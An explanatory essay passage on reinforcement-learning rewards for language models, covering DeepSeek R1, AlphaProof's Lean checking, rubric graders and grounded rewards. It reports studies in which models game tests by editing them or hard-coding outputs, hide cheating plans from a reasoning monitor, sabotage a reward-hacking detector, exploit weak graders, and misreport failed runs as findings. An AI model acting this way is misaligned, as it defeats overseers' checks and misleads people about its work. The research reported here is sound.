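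If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. According to Lambert, developers therefore often choose questions that the model gets right about 20% to 80% of the time. This is also part of why the method needed a capable model to begin with. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. In 16 attempts, a model that gets a question right 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success, while a model that gets it right once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance. The second model would almost always learn nothing from such a question, much like the robot in the twenty-turn maze. Lambert notes that several sources date the method's success to the stronger base models available from about 2024.

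R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the model answered each question 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. Both results are far above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. No rule rewarded these habits directly, but they spread because answers containing them were more often correct.

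### Why DeepSeek avoided a reward model, and where it used one

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek give two reasons for not using a neural reward model on reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training, as Karpathy had argued earlier. Retraining the reward model to fix this would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training process.

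Automatic checks allowed a much weaker drift penalty. DeepSeek set its weight at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point. It trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Lambert reports that many developers have dropped the penalty altogether for mathematics, although some have brought it back to keep training stable on long tasks.

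R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but people preferred the result. DeepSeek also trained R1 on example answers, and in the last stage of reinforcement learning it used reward models for helpfulness and safety on general questions.

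| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage barely changed the mathematics and programming scores, which earlier stages had already raised, but it greatly improved the chat scores. Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because the helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, made using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, one of the two chat tests in the table.

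DeepSeek used the rewards for general questions and preferences only in the final 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It therefore treated learned preferences as a fallback, in line with the second thesis. Guo and colleagues consider scaling up reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

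### AlphaProof: a reward from a proof checker

A proof can't be checked against a known final answer, so researchers use software such as Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician can write a theorem and its proof. Lean's kernel, a small central program, then checks that every step follows from the axioms.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that turns proving theorems in Lean into something like a board game. The state is the list of facts established and goals still to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that takes the proof a step further. A neural network and a tree search choose the moves, much as in AlphaGo Zero.

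AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so a proof of eight tactics has a return of −8. This encourages short proofs, just as a penalty for each step encourages a maze robot to finish quickly. If a tactic splits the problem into separate goals, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. Suppose one split leaves goals that need one and seven more tactics, while another leaves two goals that need four each. Adding up the tactics would give −8 in both cases. AlphaProof's rule gives −7 for the first and −4 for the second, which encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

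This formula has no term for correctness. An attempt succeeds only when Lean accepts the proof, and AlphaProof discards failed attempts before updating the network. It therefore learns only from proofs that Lean has verified, and the −1 per step serves only to favour shorter ones.

A Go program can start every game from an empty board, but AlphaProof needed a supply of problems, and people had written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones, with several versions of each. In a test on 50 problems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experts judged 60% of the translations correct. Lean limited the harm from errors, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check the result just as reliably.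 Preparing this training material took the equivalent of running one Google AI chip for about 100,000 days, compared with 80,000 days for the main reinforcement learning.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including one that only five human contestants solved. It and a separate geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the contest problems by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each problem it solved, far more time than the contestants had. For each one, it generated many easier or related variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

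AlphaProof's reward, like the reward in Go, took little effort. Most of the work went into the problems, the search and the network. Hubert and colleagues also note that research mathematicians invent new concepts and decide which questions are interesting. The reward doesn't cover that work, because Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In 2026, AI systems became able to translate long published proofs into Lean. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, had taken people around 20 years of combined work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI announced a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid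 flow, with a Lean proof. It established that a fluid driven by an outside force can develop a "blowup", a point where the solution breaks down.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the manuscripts to an internal frontier model. The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

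About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A proof checker catches mistakes such as sign errors. But Lean checks a finished proof the same way whoever wrote it, so these results don't show what reward the model was trained on. AlphaProof is clearer evidence that a system can learn to prove things from a proof checker.

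### What a checked proof can leave open

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a reader has to confirm that it is the intended theorem. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more and a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

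A Lean expert would spot that mistake immediately, but other statements take far longer to check. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

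Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena suggests that the company released what it had while some of the formal proofs were unfinished.

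The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers issued a fix an hour after another user reported the flaw. Before the fix, a malicious program could have made Lean accept any theorem, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have the same flaw, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit different bugs in both.

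Flaws like these matter more when a proof checker supplies the reward, because a system that trains on millions of attempts may find them by accident. AlphaProof's training software used a special placeholder for unfinished goals, and a careless design might have let the agent use it as a proof. DeepMind therefore ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

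### How three kinds of check compare

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether the checker has bugs |
| Known final answer | The answer matches the recorded one | The reasoning, and whether the recorded answer is right |
| Software tests | The program gives the expected results for the tested inputs | Other inputs, security, readability, and whether the tests match the request |

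A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. If the reward checked only the final answer, training would reinforce this invalid method. Flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer by luck on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. A designer can therefore make a known-answer reward more reliable by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess.

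Of the three, software tests leave the largest gap between passing the check and being correct. Lambert gives the example of a program that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with a test that the tenth is 55. A program that returns 55 for every input passes. More tests would catch this one, but any finite set of tests leaves most possible inputs untried. An agent working on a real software project can often read the tests too, and sometimes edit them.

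### Passing the tests without doing the task

One way to measure this behaviour is to set tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, in one version by changing a single expected result. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a sign of cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on real software projects. Models cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for particular inputs or redefining what it means for two values to be equal.

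The researchers also tried several remedies:

- **Stricter instructions.** Telling the model to stop if the tests were wrong cut GPT-5's cheating on short programming tasks from over 80% to about 1%, but had much less effect on the larger projects.
- **Restricted access.** Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, though it also made honest work harder. Making the test files read-only prevented edits but not special cases.
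- **A way out.** Letting the model report that a task was impossible reduced GPT-5's rate on one set of larger projects from 54% to 9%.
- **Monitoring.** Other language models that reviewed the work caught most of the cheating on short tasks, but considerably less on the larger projects.

These figures describe how models from 2025 behaved after training when given impossible tasks, which put more pressure on a model to cheat than ordinary tasks do. They don't measure how often the same models cheat on tasks they can solve.

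Monitoring gets harder if developers make it part of the reward. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training. A second model that read its written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. It kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans, which matches Byrnes's point about penalties for lying.

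Learning to cheat on tests can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to behave worse on every test of misbehaviour, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

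Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in chat but not in more complex tasks where it acted as an agent. Three other remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The last of these reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time, probably because the instruction stopped the model from associating cheating with being a bad actor in general.

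That result suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine what a system learns. The model earned the same reward by the same means with and without the instruction, yet it behaved very differently afterwards. The boat in *CoastRunners* also exploited its score, but what it learned affected only how it played the game. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in normal training, because the company chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model the knowledge to exploit them. It does give developers a reason to fix a faulty test even when the cheating looks harmless.

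### Karpathy's objection to one number at the end

Karpathy had wanted developers to use real objectives, but after they did, he grew skeptical of reward functions. The Decoder reports that he called them "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and thought them poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem-solving. He still considered reinforcement learning better than imitating human answers and expected its use to grow substantially, but he thought the largest advances would come from methods not yet invented.

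In 2025 Karpathy added another objection, which would apply even to a perfect check. A model may work on a task for minutes or hours and receive a single number at the end. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". After a long piece of work, people review which parts went well and which didn't, and Karpathy wanted models to learn from a similar review.

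The group of four answers shows what Karpathy means. The answer 77 scored +1.73, and the algorithm applies that score to every word in it. If the model first counted 9 as a prime and then corrected itself, training would reinforce the mistake along with the correction. Such errors tend to average out because mistakes appear more often in answers that fail, but this takes many attempts. A pass or fail also carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is.

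The objection applies to R1's training more than to automatic checks in general. AlphaGo Zero also received only one result per game, but its search gave it a target for every move. AlphaProof's search and value estimates provide similarly detailed signals within a proof. Some language model developers have since looked for more detailed signals too. For MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a specialist model for each subject and used these specialists to score a student model's answers piece by piece. Lambert reports that the student learned more efficiently than it would have with whole-answer scores alone, and matched the strongest specialist in every subject.

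### When random rewards raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues tested whether a model that improves after training on a correct check does so because of the check. They replaced the reward with useless or misleading ones, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Approximate gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
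|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24 |
| Random, regardless of the answer | 21 |

Random rewards gave more than two-thirds of the improvement that correct rewards did, but they generally did not help models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the open model OLMo.

The researchers traced the effect to the learning algorithm's limit on how far each update can change a word's probability. Because of this limit, random rewards, which should push the model in no particular direction, tend to favour whatever it already prefers. Suppose an update can raise or lower a probability by at most 20% of its current value, and the model picks a certain word 90% of the time. The upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 72% restrains changes.

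This model's existing preference happened to be useful. The model often worked through problems by writing code, which it couldn't run, and it was more accurate when it wrote code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from about 65% to over 90%. The other models didn't have an equally helpful tendency to strengthen.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that some of the gains may reflect better recall, because the same Qwen model had probably seen many of the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word in more than half of the cases, but it never did so on a newer set of problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

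A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. To attribute the gain to the reward, a researcher should also train with a random reward, use models from more than one family and test on new problems. R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME is probably too large to explain this way, though it came from a different model and test.

Even a correct reward may mainly bring out abilities that a model already has. One way to investigate is to count a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts were correct, the estimated chance of at least one success in k is

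pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct attempt out of ten, pass@1 is 10% and pass@5 is 50%. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after training on automatic checks in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when k was large. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried.

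Guo and colleagues similarly describe their results as unlocking potential already present in the base model. Lambert lists the question as open. AlphaProof is evidence that training can sometimes add more. Its final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search per problem. Versions from early in its training couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search.

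## Medical answers and writing: rewards from written grading criteria

A reply to a patient's question, like a summary, has no single correct wording that a program could check it against. Developers increasingly handle such tasks with a *rubric*, a list of grading criteria that an expert or a language model writes for one question. A second language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

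*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first. Three items worth fewer points cover the working and the patient's data, and an answer loses a point if it doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection.

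To turn the marks into a reward between 0 and 1, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers the positive criteria and the second covers the negative ones, so an answer earns credit for avoiding a listed fault. With a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", the formula reduces to a verifiable reward of the kind used in mathematics. Many developers now combine the two. Lambert says that a clean split between human feedback and automatic checks is rare in practice, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of checks and rubrics beat either alone.

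### A long answer that beats a better short one

Suppose someone asks how to treat an ankle they sprained this morning. A short answer is to rest it and see a doctor if they can't put weight on it. A longer answer adds ice, a bandage and a raised foot, but it also includes a hot bath that evening, which can make the swelling worse, and a promise that every sprain heals within a week. This example and its grading weights are invented.

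| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 5 | yes | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | yes | yes |
| Mentions ice, a bandage or raising the foot | 3 | no | yes |
| Recommends heat on the first day | −2 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | (5 + 4 + 2)/14 = 0.79 | (5 + 4 + 3)/14 = 0.86 |

The long answer scores higher despite its harmful advice. If the penalty for recommending heat is doubled to 4, the short answer scores 0.81 and the long one 0.75. But if the hot bath is then removed from the long answer and the false promise about healing stays, the long answer gets a perfect score. No criterion covers that promise, and the person who wrote the rubric would have had to predict it to include one.

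### How well model graders agree with doctors

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). The criteria, which doctors wrote for each conversation, range from medical accuracy to tone, and some are negative. The grader sees the criteria but not their weights.

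Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a language model can apply such criteria by comparing several graders with medical experts on about 3,200 separate marks, using a different set of rubrics. Their measure, the macro-F1 score, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't do well by passing everything. Four strong models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The strong models' scores are within the range of agreement between human experts reported for HealthBench.

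That is a good result, but the experts and graders were marking answers by GPT-4 models that had never trained against these graders. The graders may be less accurate on answers from a model trained against them, as reward models can be.

### Rubrics against plain ratings

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's responses. On HealthBench, the model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings from 1 to 10. In a parallel experiment with science questions, the gain on a hard multiple-choice test was up to 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than rubrics written for each question.

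In the best method, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This replaced the weighted sum and left the weight of each criterion to the grader.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which doctors' rubrics were available, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
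| Plain ratings | 23.9% |
| Ratings by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed ratings with a reference answer, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the grader what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric. When given a reference answer, a language model wrote rubrics about as useful as the doctors'.

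In a separate set of runs, the model scored 37.2% both with and without negative criteria. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models write poor negative criteria because writing them requires predicting which mistakes another model will make.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the main test answers, so the HealthBench gains could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to accept rather than from learning medicine. The multiple-choice test avoids this problem, but the gain there was much smaller. The plain ratings also came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with human feedback.

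### Higher marks for worse answers

The following year, another Scale AI team, including several of the same researchers, tested whether the improvement was real. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

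| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Most of the model's apparent improvement late in training with the weak grader was not real. Its score on HealthBench, which a different model graded, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The same kind of over-optimisation occurs with reward models. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score rose until late in training and stayed near its peak. Larger versions of the trained model exploited the weak grader just as much.

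The graders made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific claim. In the ankle example, a grader might accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as a warning about being unable to put weight on the ankle. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

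A better grader didn't solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel of three models to compare answers from before and after training on medical questions with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers had become almost three times as long.

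The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what belongs in an answer than all the ways it could go wrong. Doctors do somewhat better, with about 22% of the weight in their HealthBench rubrics for being correct or leaving something out. The evidence is a correlation, though, and the researchers did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the errors disappeared.

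The judges without a rubric also had criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and required them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This favours the untrained model's style. No doctor or patient compared the answers, so the size of the decline remains uncertain, but a loss of factual accuracy matters in medicine regardless of how much one values brevity.

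The team also let the untrained model read the medical criteria before answering, and it earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel. Models trained with the weak grader always fell more than 0.45 short of what they could earn by reading the criteria. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics required once it knew what that was, which suggests that training largely taught it to guess what a grader would look for.

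### Attempts to stop the exploitation

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that trained models gained credit just by declaring their answers correct or claiming to meet the criteria. Its remedy is to make the grader quote the words that satisfy each criterion and to cancel the credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading. After 600 steps of one training run, all eight answers to 41.2% of the questions earned full marks, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those questions.

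Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step and monitors the result with a stronger grader from another model family. The stronger grader can expose the training grader's quirks, but not a fault that no criterion mentions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the grader a known bias to study when training starts to exploit it.

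Model graders have biases of their own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve of them in several languages. Most favoured longer answers more than people did, and most also favoured answers from models related to them.

Clear criteria don't remove the second of these biases. Pombal and colleagues converted programming tests into criteria, so that running a program would show whether it met each one, and asked models to mark the code without running it. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. On HealthBench, this bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and negative criteria were especially vulnerable to it. Taking a majority vote of graders from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

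### When people do the grading

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has used human graders to compare models on its own staff's work. For the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including writing short research reports, designing graphics and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

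Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

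In a weighted total, enough good points can outweigh these faults, like the hot bath in the ankle example. But an editor or a doctor may consider one such fault decisive. A designer could give any answer with a serious fault a reward of 0, but the reward would then be sparse.

In November, Epoch published a new round with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A developer who relied on the index alone could overestimate how ready these models are for real work.

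### Programming in ordinary language, or human feedback at one remove

Like a programmed reward, a rubric has criteria and weights that somebody chooses before the model writes anything. Anyone can read the list, dispute an item or change a number, which nobody can do with the millions of parameters inside a reward model. Rubrics also fail in the same way as hand-written rewards. The medical rubrics that encouraged long, inaccurate answers had the same defect as a driving reward that leaves out comfort, and using a better grader didn't fix it.

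On the other view, the written criteria determine only part of the reward. A computer can't apply a criterion such as "explains the risk in a reassuring tone" without a language model to interpret it, and developers have usually trained that model on people's preferences as well as their writing. The growing exploitation of GPT-4o-mini matches what Karpathy predicted for reward models fitted to human ratings. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by letting the grader decide how to weigh the criteria, which makes the reward depend less on fixed rules and more on the grader's judgment.

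How far each view holds depends on the criterion. "Recommends about 150 milliequivalents" is close to a programmed check, and two competent graders will rarely disagree on it. The score for "reassuring tone" depends on the grader's taste, which comes indirectly from the people whose preferences shaped the grader. Most criteria in the bicarbonate rubric are specific like the first example, while many in HealthBench require judgment like the second.

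The amount of human judgement also varies. Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, one language model wrote the rubrics and another applied them. People contributed mainly through the reference answers, though stronger language models may have written some of those.

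## Health and tutoring agents: rewards from measured outcomes

An expert who grades a fitness plan with a rubric judges it before anyone has followed it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed rewarding an agent for what happens afterwards. They call the expert's grade "prejudgement" and argue that it limits how well the agent can perform, because the agent gets no reward for finding a better strategy if the rater doesn't appreciate it.

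Silver and Sutton want *grounded rewards*, meaning signals that come from the environment. A health assistant could earn reward for changes in the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor for exam results. An agent that looks for stronger materials could learn from measurements of tensile strength. They describe these agents as possibilities and report no experiments with them.

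AlphaGo's Move 37 suggests that human ratings can limit what an agent learns, since raters would probably have marked the move down. But an agent can still surpass its raters' own ability. Labellers who compared summaries helped train a model that wrote better ones than the Reddit users had. Silver and Sutton also make the broader claim that agents trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The narrower claim, that human ratings won't reward improvements the raters fail to recognise, is easier to defend.

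### Reading the recipe and tasting the cake

People can supply grounded rewards too. For Silver and Sutton, a reward is grounded if the judgement comes after the result, whether a person or a machine makes it. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good does not. Reports of tiredness after exercise or pain from a headache are also grounded.

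The same report can be a measurement or a guess, depending on the aim. An eater's opinion directly measures whether a dessert is pleasant, but it is only a guess about whether the dessert lowers cholesterol. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's medical advice is usually a guess too, because the user gives it before trying the advice. Ratings of this kind were part of the reward for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

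A grounded reward can also be a poor proxy for the user's goal. For example, beta-blockers, a common type of heart medicine, lower resting heart rate without improving fitness. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit and "likes", which are easy to measure but often poor measures of what a user wants.

### A fitness agent with two levels of reward

An agent that maximised one fixed signal would be hard to steer towards whatever its user wanted. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level scheme in which a neural network computes the reward by combining measured signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. At the lower level, the agent learns to increase this reward, while at the upper level, the user's satisfaction changes how the network combines the signals.

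They give no formula, but a simple invented version would be

R = a·H + b·S + c·T

where H is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, S is the change in nightly sleep in hours, and T is the change in daily steps in thousands. Suppose all three weights start at 1 and the agent compares two training plans.

| Plan | H | S | T | Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 4, 0.5 |
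|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 3 | −1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Moderate training | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The agent first chooses a week of hard training. The user is exhausted and rates it 3 out of 10, then rates a week of moderate training 8 out of 10. The upper level raises the weight for sleep and lowers the weight for steps until the moderate plan scores higher. The user has supplied only two ratings, alongside thousands of readings from the tracker. This is what Silver and Sutton mean by saying that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of autonomous learning.

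This system still uses human feedback, but the user no longer approves each piece of advice, so the agent can find a plan that no trainer would have suggested. Even two of the strongest advocates of measured rewards rely on people to decide what to measure and how much each measurement should count.

Silver and Sutton consider this a safety benefit. Their example is the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources. With two levels, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming the system, but add that the approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

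### Exam results arrive late and vary for many reasons

The best evidence for grounded rewards comes from tasks with fast, clear results. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof, which learned from a proof checker, as an early example of the approach. They also list data centre cooling among earlier successes of reinforcement learning, citing a 2016 DeepMind report of a 40% cut in Google's cooling bill. Energy use is easy to measure, and reducing it is nearly the whole aim as long as the servers stay cool.

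An exam mark arrives after months of lessons and depends on many things besides the tutor. If a tutoring agent tried a new way of explaining verbs that raised marks by a tenth of a standard deviation, it would need about 1,570 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two groups. For an improvement of a hundredth of a standard deviation, it would need about 157,000 in each group. Such comparisons are possible for a language app with millions of users but not for an agent that learns from one student.

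A tutoring agent could learn faster from weekly quizzes that predict the exam result, but quiz scores, like exam marks, are a proxy for what students learn. The agent could raise exam marks by drilling students on the most likely questions. If the reward is the average mark of those who take the exam, the agent could also raise it by persuading weak students not to take the exam.

Silver and Sutton suggest that the time it takes to see real-world results may naturally slow AI self-improvement, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials. But the delay also means it takes longer to discover that a measured reward was misleading.

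### "Reward is enough"

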